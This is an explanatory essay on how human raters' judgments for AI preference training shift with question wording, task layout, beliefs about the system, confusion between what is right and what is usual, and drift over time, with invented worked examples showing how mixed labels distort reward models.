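People can also answer the same question differently if they learn what their answers will be used for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this with the ultimatum game in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject small shares because they consider them unfair.

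*Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. The researchers told some responders that their choices would train an AI to make offers. These responders held out for fairer shares than the others, at a cost to themselves, whether or not they could benefit from a fairer AI.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two earlier experiments by the same team. Participants decided whether to accept each of 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. In the first experiment, 110 people were told that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and 103 were told nothing about training. The people training the AI accepted significantly fewer offers of $3 or less, but the two groups did not differ on higher offers.

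Participants who expected to meet the AI themselves might have been hoping for better offers in the later session. The researchers therefore added a group to the second experiment whose AI would deal only with other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the participants who expected to meet the AI, and both groups rejected them significantly more often than the control group.

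Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. People might reject fewer unfair offers with more money at stake. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about the AI in every round, while the control group saw neither, so feeling watched may have contributed to the difference.

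Responders always chose whether to accept or reject. Their answers show what they will settle for when no AI is learning from them, but when one is, the answers seem to partly reflect what they think the AI should offer, which is a personal normative belief. The same effect would distort an attempt to learn usual practice from people's behavior. Managers who knew that their letters would train an assistant might write more honest references than they normally do, and the developer would then overestimate how common honest references are.

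The change can persist after the training ends. In the 2024 study, participants who had trained an AI behaved the same way when they played again, even after being told that their choices would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. If the same happens to raters, someone who has spent weeks teaching a system to be fair may still apply that standard when asked only what people usually do.

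It is less clear why people respond this way, since the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three, told the university that people may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the task may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), looked at this in three experiments. This time the AI would learn how to respond to offers, and some participants would make offers to it themselves in a later session. For them, accepting low offers was the profitable strategy, because it earned money immediately and could teach the AI to accept their own low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The rejections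 are good evidence that participants weren't calculating how to earn the most money, but weaker evidence about how carefully they thought, since someone could deliberate and still decide that a fair AI was worth a few cents.

### Rewording a question about preference

If wording affects raters this much, developers could try to choose a question that gets them to judge the way the training method assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports an attempt to do this with a simple computer game. Participants learned how a delivery vehicle scores points (−1 for each move, +1 for each coin and +50 for reaching the goal) and then compared pairs of short paths.

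Two reasonable standards can rank such paths differently. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. On path A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a score of −3 + 2 = −1. On path B, it makes three moves toward the goal and collects nothing, for a score of −3. Path A has the better score so far, but path B reflects better decisions because it leaves the vehicle only two moves from the goal, so it can finish with −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 points. Path A leaves it eight moves away, so it can finish with only −1 − 8 + 50 = 41.

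The researchers asked three groups of nine people each a different question about the same pairs: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes moved answers toward the first standard by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decisions moved them slightly toward the second, but not significantly. The groups were very small, and the test compares individual answers, many of which came from the same person, so it may overstate the certainty of the result.

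In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, and ten people answered each question. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get raters to consider where the vehicle would end up as well as the points it collected. Answers did not shift significantly in that direction, but they did shift significantly toward judging the quality of the decisions. The author of a question evidently can't be sure which standard the raters will take from it.

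The researchers also used the answers to train reward functions. In the first version of the game, both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the plain question did. In the version with tunnels, the question about where to start helped, while the one about decision-making gave mixed results.

Explicitly teaching people a standard changed their answers more reliably than changing the question did. The researchers taught each group of ten people to calculate one of the two standards and let them practice with feedback. Their answers moved significantly toward the standard they had learned. When people learned in one game and then judged paths in another, only the points standard carried over significantly. The researchers suspect that calculating the quality of decisions while learning a new game tired people out. Raters who must apply an unfamiliar definition of "appropriate"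 or "usual" all day could have the same difficulty.

### What raters expect of the system

Raters may also adjust their answers to what they think the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to make mistakes has a good reason to prefer the longer road.

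To test whether people reason this way, the researchers showed one group a video of a self-driving car that obeyed traffic laws and avoided obstacles. A second group saw a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

People who had seen the crashes favored the cautious car more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is more likely to be the more cautious, by 31 percentage points (65.5% to 34.5% if there are no ties). Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covers only 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because of strict attention checks, and only the answers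 they were extremely confident about, so raters with more doubts may react differently.

A rater might believe that a manager should write the intern a specific reference letter, but prefer a vague one from an AI assistant because they think assistants often invent details. The same person can therefore answer "What should the manager write?" and "What should this assistant write?" differently, even though both questions are about what is right.

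Whether raters should make such allowances depends on how unreliable the system is. Dandekar and colleagues simulated a program that crosses a grid with a goal and two cliffs and sometimes moves at random. When it moved at random half the time, preferences from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who assumed it made no mistakes. When it moved at random only 10% of the time, the rater who assumed no mistakes did better, with a score of 3.11 compared with 1.47 for the rater who knew about the random moves.

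### The same question on a different screen

Even the layout of a task can change the labels. Kern and colleagues asked 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. All read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Each tweet received three sets of labels in each layout.

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
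|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech first, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language first, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of tweets labeled as hate speech was a quarter higher in the fourth layout than in the first, although the tweets and definitions were the same. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It also takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice. In the last two layouts, raters applied each label less often when it came second, possibly because they were tired after going through up to 50 tweets.

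The researchers then trained a language model on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 0.772, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the other four models. The other four models' predictions agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90) but less with those of the single-screen model (0.68 to 0.75). For hate speech, the differences between models followed a less clear pattern. Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts, so they do not seem to have learned five distinct standards.

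Researchers who compare "should" with "usually" could mistake an effect of layout or order for an effect of wording if they put the two questions on different screens or always ask the same one first. OpenAI's personal and "world" rankings have this weakness.

### Answers without a settled opinion

The same person sometimes gives different answers to the same question about the same item. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had scored exactly the same exchange more than once, and examined 44 cases in which the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored an exchange consisting of "Hello" and the assistant's friendly reply three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

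The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, as answers from raters with no real opinion to report. They attributed 14 to opinions that people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Four cases looked like misreadings and one like a real but unsettled view. The classification depends on the researchers' interpretation of the content. All 44 cases are inconsistent, so they do not show how often raters contradict themselves.

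Changing the wording of the items, rather than the question, can produce similar swings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to an AI are, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests they judged equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two requests were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater might see a slight difference between these requests, but hardly enough to justify a 100-point gap.

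Less consistent raters also rated harm about 13 points lower on average, which helps explain why removing the most inconsistent ones changed so many majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased in one direction. However, the scale itself may explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

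An experiment comparing "should" with "usually" would need to account for people changing their answers even when the question stays the same. In the small retest described earlier, people favored the same response only 68% of the time. If 32% of choices changed when a researcher replaced "should" with "usually", the new word might have had no effect. The researcher could estimate how many choices would change anyway by asking another group the same question twice.

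Raters can answer consistently without understanding the question as the developer meant it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning every time. Similarly, a rater who always reads "better" as "more usual" would pass a consistency test. To find such raters, a developer would need another method, such as interviewing raters about how they interpreted the instructions.

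## Whether answers drift between "should" and "usually"

An interview can reveal that a rater takes "better" to mean "more usual" at the time, but the same rater may read the word differently after another thousand comparisons, and people hired next month may read it differently too. This is question drift, a change between raters or over time in the question they are in effect answering, while the wording stays the same.

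Drift between raters means that people who see the same instruction answer different questions. Drift within a session happens when one rater starts by answering "should" and gradually shifts to "usually" over several hours. Drift across months can happen the same way, but it can also come from turnover, when new raters arrive and the instructions stay the same.

A rater's answers can change without drift. A rater who comes to think that honest references do more harm than good will stop choosing the accurate letter, but is still answering the "should" question. A rater who reasons that everyone writes glowing letters, so a glowing letter must be acceptable, is also still answering it. Psychologists have mostly studied reasoning like the second rater's, in which a belief about one kind of norm influences an answer about the other. Such reasoning can produce the same labels as question drift,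 so a developer can't tell the two apart from the labels alone.

### From common to right

Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, tested whether people use how common a behavior is as a shortcut for judging whether it is moral. In nine experiments, commonness consistently influenced these judgments. According to Deutchman and colleagues' summary, people judged both selfish and generous acts as more moral when they were common than when they were rare. Björn Lindström told Karolinska Institutet (2017) that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

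Deutchman and colleagues examined which beliefs change when people learn that an act is common. In five studies, 2,270 people read short scenes about behavior such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch, and rated the behavior on 100-point scales. After a filler task, usually ten trivia questions, they read the same scenes with the added information that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene were doing it, and rated the behavior again. The table gives the average change in standard deviations (d).

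| Question | After reading that 80% do it | After reading that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Do other people approve of it, or think one should do it? | 0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral do other people think it is? | 0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral do you personally think it is? | 0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely would you be to do it? | 0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that an act was common greatly changed how much participants thought others approved of it, but barely changed their own moral judgment of it. Across the studies, the two groups' changes in perceived approval differed by 24 to 30 points on the 100-point scale, while their changes in personal moral judgment differed by 1 to 6 points.

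Even before participants received any information, estimates of how many people would do something correlated at 0.73 with ratings of how far others think one should do it, but only at 0.35 with personal moral judgments. So if a question is about other people's views, the word "should" does little to keep usual practice out of the answer. Social Chemistry 101 asked its raters what share of people would agree with a rule, and they may have relied partly on how many people follow it.

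The information moved personal judgments about 6 points more for conventions, such as being quiet in a library, than for harmful acts. Many things that raters judge in an AI system's writing, such as how formal a letter is or how it opens, are closer to conventions than to harm. What raters think is usual may therefore affect their own views on these points more than their views on lying.

It is unclear why Lindström's experiments found a consistent effect on moral judgment when these studies found almost none on personal views. One possible reason is that Deutchman and colleagues asked about familiar misdeeds, on which people had already made up their minds. Their pooled results also leave out good deeds, because participants' initial ratings of those were so high that they had little room to rise.

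*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* reports the same association in a survey of more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated how frequent and how justified they thought eight questionable behaviors were, including cheating on taxes. People who thought a behavior was more frequent also tended to find it more justified. The survey can't show which belief came first. Someone who sees nothing wrong with cheating on taxes may assume that many others do it, which would be false consensus rather than an inference from common to right.

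### From right to common

In 2015, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas argued that people do not separate the two kinds of norm as clearly as researchers do. They first used the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two ideas share a response key, and found that participants strongly associated "common" with "moral". In further experiments, participants inferred that common behavior was morally required, and vice versa.

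Participants also confused the two ideas when recalling them. This may be the most important finding for raters, who may read instructions on Monday and be working from memory by Thursday. A rater who remembers "choose the letter a manager should send" as "choose the letter a manager would send" is answering a different question without noticing. The recall experiments did not involve rating work, so they show only that this confusion is possible.

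People don't always assume that others do what is right. In Plaß's experiment, far more participants expected others to approve of a fair share than to give one. When asked how many people performed a specific act, respondents seem to keep that estimate reasonably separate from their belief about what others approve of.

### What people mean by "normal"

People can read some words as meaning both "should" and "usually" at once. In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as hours of television per day. They randomly assigned each person to estimate the average, ideal or normal amount.

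| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |
| Books read a year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the "normal" amount was between the average and the ideal. The last two rows of the table are among the exceptions. Across all 20, both the average and the ideal helped predict what people called normal, and the average counted about twice as much. Bear and Knobe picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the results do not show how often the two differ in everyday life.

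A later experiment tested whether ideals cause the difference. The researchers invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed 302 people 100 examples of different lengths, each graded from A to F for how well it worked. They varied both the average length and the length that earned an A. Participants then adjusted a picture to show either a normal stagnar or an average one. When the best length was longer, those asked for a normal stagnar made it longer, while those asked for an average one made it slightly shorter. Participants could evidently separate the average from the ideal when asked for the average, so it was the word "normal" that led them to mix the two.

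The phrase "good example" has the same problem. Bear and Knobe had people rate descriptions of teachers, dogs, grandmothers and other familiar categories. Descriptions that seemed more average scored higher as good or typical examples, and so did descriptions that seemed more ideal. The most average grandmother, who loves her grandchildren but is occasionally grumpy, scored lower than a sweeter, less average one who knits and tells stories. If a developer asks for "a good example of a reference letter", raters may favor one that falls between a typical letter and an ideal one.

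Each of these participants combined the two questions into a single answer rather than switching between them, so a developer who asked them which question they had in mind might not get a useful reply. Instructions that use "average" or "how many managers" avoid the problem more reliably than those that use "normal".

### When bad cases become rare

An answer about what should happen can also depend on what has been usual in the rater's queue. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments on people. The researchers sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, based on how acceptable online raters had already judged each one to be. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them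 it was a remedy for itching.

Half the students saw a constant share of unethical proposals, one third. For the other half, the share was a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. By the end, this second group was rejecting ambiguous proposals that it would have approved at the start, while the first group's judgments did not change.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people looked for blue dots among purple ones or threatening faces among neutral ones. The pattern persisted with dots even when the researchers warned participants that blue would become rarer, told them to be consistent and paid some of them for consistency. The researchers did not try warnings or payment with the ethics task. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

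These students were still judging what researchers should be allowed to do, not what is usually done, but their standard depended on the other proposals they had seen. The same thing could happen in AI training, because the worst responses become rarer as a system improves. Raters might then call milder responses harmful, and the developer could mistake the raters' stricter standard for a worse system. These were laboratory experiments, and none tested this prediction on people who rate AI outputs.

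Later work supports the effect but narrows the conditions for it. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated the dots and ethics tasks with 60 people aged about 22 on average and 60 aged about 70. The older group's standards shifted less in both tasks. To explain the difference, the researchers used a model by Robert Wilson, in which the probability of rejecting a proposal is

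P(reject) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁f + b₂F + b₃C)))

Here f is how unethical the current proposal is, F is a running total for earlier proposals, and C is a running total of the person's earlier answers. Recent items count most in both totals, and the b's are weights. Earlier proposals push the judgment in the opposite direction, so an ambiguous proposal seems mild after a shocking one. Earlier answers make people more likely to repeat themselves. When shocking proposals become rare, the contrast fades and people reject more of the ambiguous ones, unless they strongly tend to repeat themselves. Devine and colleagues found that the older adults repeated their answers more. The model applies to any sequence of items, so the order of a rater's queue can affect answers even if the mix stays constant.

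Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, the 51 participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When the computer told them after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer of them blue. An experiment with shapes gave similar results, except that people who had received feedback first did not expand the category after the feedback stopped. Developers could give such feedback on whether a response breaks a written rule, but there is no answer key for a rater's own view of what a manager should do.

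In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor question whether the effect is universal. They cite experiments in which it appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also describe a 2022 finding by Levari that the effect shrinks or disappears if the category becomes more extreme as it becomes rarer. This fits range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by its position between the extremes they have seen and by its rank among the other items. If the theory applies to raters, keeping some very bad responses in every batch might steady their standards. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the original effect in two further experiments, but only with colors.

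### Drift among people who label data

The evidence that raters drift within a session is clearest for factual labels, where researchers can check accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines 2,571 online workers who each labeled 200 small photographs, with ten attention checks mixed in. Eighteen workers (0.7%) were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then deteriorated sharply and failed four checks. Another declined more gradually, partly recovered, and failed two.

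Chance may explain the drop for some of the 18 workers, since a worker who is right 80% of the time throughout has roughly a 3% chance of a drop that large. Falling accuracy in naming pictures also suggests tiredness or boredom rather than a new reading of the question. But the worker who declined gradually shows that a worker's labels can become less reliable while the worker still passes most attention checks.

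Changes between days are harder to interpret because there is often no right answer. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled passages from research papers, partly for whether a rhetorical device was annoying. Without telling them, the researchers showed each person 80 items twice. One person gave the same label both times to 61 items, and the other to 67. The second person's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. A gradual loss of attention would not produce this jump, so the person may have started the second batch with a lower threshold for calling something annoying.

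Raters can drift apart over a longer project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes three native speakers of Setswana who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in eight batches. Agreement, measured by kappa, fell by more than 0.32 over the project. Two of the three raters changed how often they repeated the same label in a row, which is consistent with labeling automatically. Kappa was 0.98 when the raters labeled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when they labeled it more than a day apart. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that they were discussing the tweets, which would make the later decline look worse than it was.

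*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) has the longest interval between rounds of these studies, but only one participant. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments, labeled what each segment did in the story, and repeated the work months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but labeled the segments differently in every myth. The labels followed much the same sequence both times, but started one step apart. A reader's interpretation can therefore change in an orderly way, although one reader can't show how common this is.

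A change in the rater pool can look like drift in individuals. For *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), researchers recruited people in several rounds to find paraphrases in news interviews. Those who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer, and the researchers could not explain why. For later studies they recruited everyone at once, which a company that hires raters continuously cannot do.

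There is less evidence about raters who compare AI responses. Ghafouri and colleagues identified inconsistent raters, one of whom gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same response, which merely repeated the prompt. Such cases, like the three-day retest described earlier, show that a rater's answers vary, but not that they move steadily in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for distortions caused by changes in a rater's state during the work, rather than by stable differences between raters. These distortions may persist through the reward model and later training.

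Moral judgments might be more stable than judgments of sentiment or style, but Rehren (2020) points out in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that researchers had rarely tested this common assumption.

These studies show that people who label data differ from one another, and that some change within a session, between days or over a longer project. None shows raters moving from "should" to "usually". The tasks mostly concerned pictures, sentiment or style, and the researchers did not ask the same people at several points in time what was right and what was common. The closest evidence for drift between raters comes from the norm experiments, in which many participants misunderstood whose view to report, but those participants were not rating AI outputs.

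### A test that asks three questions

A developer could check for this kind of drift directly. The following test and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any of these studies.

The developer shows the two letters for the intern to 1,200 raters and asks each rater only one randomly assigned question, because answering one could influence the answer to another. Four hundred answer "Which letter should the manager send?", another 400 answer "Which letter would most managers send?", and the last 400 answer the vague question "Which letter is better?"

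Suppose 80% favor the accurate letter when the question is what the manager should do, and 30% when it is what is usual. If a share q of raters reads the vague question as "usual" and the rest read it as "should", support for the accurate letter is

0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.8 − 0.5q

If 60% of the last group choose the accurate letter, then 0.8 − 0.5q = 0.6, and q = 0.4. About 40% of raters would be answering the "usually" question. With S, U and V as the support under "should", "usually" and the vague question, the general formula is

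q = (S − V) / (S − U)

All three percentages are estimates from samples, so q is uncertain too. Its approximate standard error is

√[Var(V) + (1 − q)²Var(S) + q²Var(U)] / (S − U)

The variance of each percentage is p(1 − p)/400, which gives 0.0006 for V, 0.0004 for S and 0.000525 for U. The standard error of q is then √0.000828 / 0.5, or about 0.06, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.29 to 0.51.

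The test works best on items where the two explicit questions get very different answers. If 70% had chosen the accurate letter as the usual one, the gap would be only 10 points. With q still at 0.4, the standard error would rise to about 0.26, too large for the estimate to be very useful.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- Every rater reads the vague question as either "should" or "usually". If half of them answered "should" and the other half chose the letter they liked, with 40% of that half liking the accurate one, support would also be 60%, although nobody was thinking about usual practice.
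- Raters do not blend the two questions. If "better" works like "normal", q measures the average pull of usual practice on the answers instead of a share of people.
- Raters who read the question as "usual" have the same opinions as everyone else. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but raters choose their own reading. If those who care less about honesty are more likely to think about usual practice, the remaining raters will favor the accurate letter by more than 80%, and the estimate of q will be too low.
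- Raters understand the explicit questions and answer independently. If each rater judges several items, the standard error has to allow for the fact that one person's answers are related.

Careless answers could also produce the same result. If two-thirds of the last group clicked at random and the rest answered "should", support would be (0.8 × 1/3) + (0.5 × 2/3), or 60%. To check, the developer can add an item on which both explicit questions get the same answer. Suppose 90% choose the same letter for both. On the vague question, that letter should then get 90% under any mixture of the two readings, but only 63% if two-thirds of the group clicked at random. An estimate of q well below 0 or above 1 would also show that some assumption is wrong.

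### Repeating the test over time

One round of the test estimates how raters divide between the readings. The developer can check for drift within a session by randomly placing the letters near its beginning or end and estimating q for each position. Checking for drift across months requires repeating all three questions about the same letters.

Repeating only the vague question would not be enough. Suppose support for the accurate letter under that question drops from 60% to 54% after six months. Any one of the four changes in the table would produce this drop.

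| What changed | "Should" | "Usually" | Vague question | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first round) | 80% | 30% | 60% | 0.40 |
| How raters read the vague question | 80% | 30% | 54% | 0.52 |
| What raters think is right | 70% | 30% | 54% | 0.40 |
| What raters think is usual | 80% | 15% | 54% | 0.40 |
| The rater pool, with new people holding different views | 74% | 24% | 54% | 0.40 |

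Only the first of the four changes is question drift. In that case, the explicit answers stay the same, but more raters read the vague question as being about usual practice. In the other three, raters divide between the two readings as before, and at least one explicit answer changes. A fall in the "should" answers shows that raters' own views have changed. To learn whether the injunctive norm has changed too, the developer would need a method that measures joint recognition, such as the coordination game.

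The explicit questions alone can't show whether the rater pool has changed or the original raters have changed their minds. To find out, the developer needs to bring back some of the original raters, ask each the same question as before, and test newcomers alongside them. If the returning raters answer as they did six months earlier and the newcomers answer differently, the pool has changed. If both groups' answers differ from the earlier ones in the same way, opinions have probably changed. The developer should compare returning raters' answers with their own earlier ones, because those who stayed may never have been typical of the original group. Newcomers may also read the vague question differently, so each group needs its own estimate of q.

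The surrounding items should also stay the same. If the letters appear among many dishonest ones in the first round and among honest ones in the second, the experiments on rare bad cases suggest that raters may judge the glowing letter more harshly in the second round, even if they still read the question the same way.

Detecting a small drift requires a large sample. With 400 raters per question per round, the standard error of the change in q is about 0.08, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.52 would not be statistically significant. The developer would need roughly 1,500 raters per question per round to have an 80% chance of detecting it. More items could reduce that number if the two explicit questions get clearly different answers on each item.

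## What a model learns when the two answers are mixed

Suppose q, the share of raters who read the vague question as "usually", rises from 0.40 to 0.52. This would change the reward model even if the developer's test didn't detect the rise. Training uses only the pooled choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in reward between the two letters is the natural logarithm of V / (1 − V), where V is the share of all raters who choose the accurate letter. In the invented test, V was 0.8 − 0.5q, which gives the gaps in this table.

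| Raters answering "usually" (q) | Raters choosing the accurate letter (V) | Accurate letter's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 52% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 |

When 40% of raters answer "usually", the accurate letter still earns the higher reward, but its lead is less than a third of what it would be if everyone answered "should". At 60%, the two letters get the same reward, although each group of raters has a clear favorite. Above 60%, the glowing letter earns the higher reward.

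Even a lead in the right direction can be too small, because the language model usually favors one kind of letter before this training starts. Developers penalize drift from the original model, and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, a 2026 paper by Eilam Shapira, Moshe Tennenholtz and Roi Reichart, gives the known formula for the best the model can do under that penalty. The new probability of a response x is proportional to

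π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is its original probability, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes nine glowing letters for every accurate one, and β is 0.5. A lead of 1.39 multiplies the odds of an accurate letter by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, so the trained model writes the accurate letter 64% of the time. A lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds by only 2.25, and the share is 20%. In the second case, most raters answered "should" and most chose the accurate letter, but the model still usually writes the glowing one.

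### Why more labels don't help

With n labels, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 1 / √(nV(1 − V)). At V = 0.6, that is 0.10 for 400 labels and 0.01 for 40,000. The extra labels bring the estimate closer to 0.41, not to 1.39. They reduce random error, but the error from raters who read "better" as "more usual" is systematic and doesn't average out. Another 40,000 raters recruited and instructed in the same way would divide in about the same proportions. If 70% of raters answered "usually", the lead would be −0.20, and a larger dataset would make the developer more confident that the glowing letter is better.

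Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the general form of this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean any information that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity or income, a momentary error of judgment, or the criterion the rater applied. They note that raters who interpret the instructions differently may be labeling according to different objectives, which describes the "should" and "usually" raters well.

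With hidden context, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option is better on average. The proof uses two imaginary cases. In both, the first option is worth 0 to everyone. In one case, the second option is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In the other, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. In both cases, half the raters choose the second option, so the data are identical, and any method that learns only from choices must give the same answer to both.

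When raters differ in taste or income, their average rating is a reasonable target because it reflects how well a response serves people overall. The purpose of averaging judgments of what is right with judgments of what is usual is less clear. Even if a developer could recover that average, they would still have to decide how to weigh the fact that a letter is common against the fact that it is dishonest.

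### A third letter that neither group would choose

For larger sets of options, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard preference learning follows a voting rule called the Borda count. For an option a, it is

BC(a) = [p(a, b₁) + p(a, b₂) + … + p(a, bₙ)] / n

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who choose a over b. The sum runs over all n options, including a itself, which counts as a tie and adds 0.5. An option that almost always wins has a Borda count well above 0.5, and one that almost always loses has a count well below it. If raters compare every pair equally often and there is enough data, one option gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

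Suppose the assistant also writes a discreet letter for the intern that truthfully praises the intern's punctuality and good humor but leaves out the mistakes. The percentages below are invented. The last column assumes that 60% of raters answer the "should" question and 40% answer the "usually" question.

| | "Should" | "Usually" | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose accurate over glowing | 80% | 30% | 60% |
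| Choose accurate over discreet | 60% | 20% | 44% |
| Choose discreet over glowing | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Borda count of the accurate letter | **0.63** | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Borda count of the discreet letter | 0.60 | 0.57 | **0.59** |
| Borda count of the glowing letter | 0.27 | **0.60** | 0.40 |

In the mixture, 56% of raters choose the discreet letter over the accurate one and 70% choose it over the glowing one, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.56 + 0.70) / 3, or about 0.59. The rewards that best fit the mixture put the discreet letter about 0.30 above the accurate one, and the accurate one about 0.47 above the glowing one. Training would therefore push the model toward leaving out the intern's mistakes. Raters would have put the accurate letter first if they had all answered "should", and the glowing one first if they had all answered "usually".

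Nobody chose this compromise, though a developer might be content with it. It depends on how many raters happened to read the question each way and which drafts were available to compare.

A simple majority would also pick the discreet letter here, since it wins both of its comparisons. But majority rule and Borda count can disagree. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters value the first option at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For the second option, 90% value it at 3 and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The first option beats each of the others by 60% to 40% and has by far the highest average value. But the second has a higher Borda count, 0.60 to 0.57, because it beats the third by 90% to 10%. Without the third option, the first would have the higher Borda count.

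The model also doesn't learn how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. Students who need the grant then lose information that matters much more to them than the small convenience matters to the majority.

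Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. If it adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently, then under mild conditions the Borda count ranks the options by their average value. Momentary errors of judgment might be random in this way, but reading "better" as "more usual" systematically favors the glowing letter over the accurate one.

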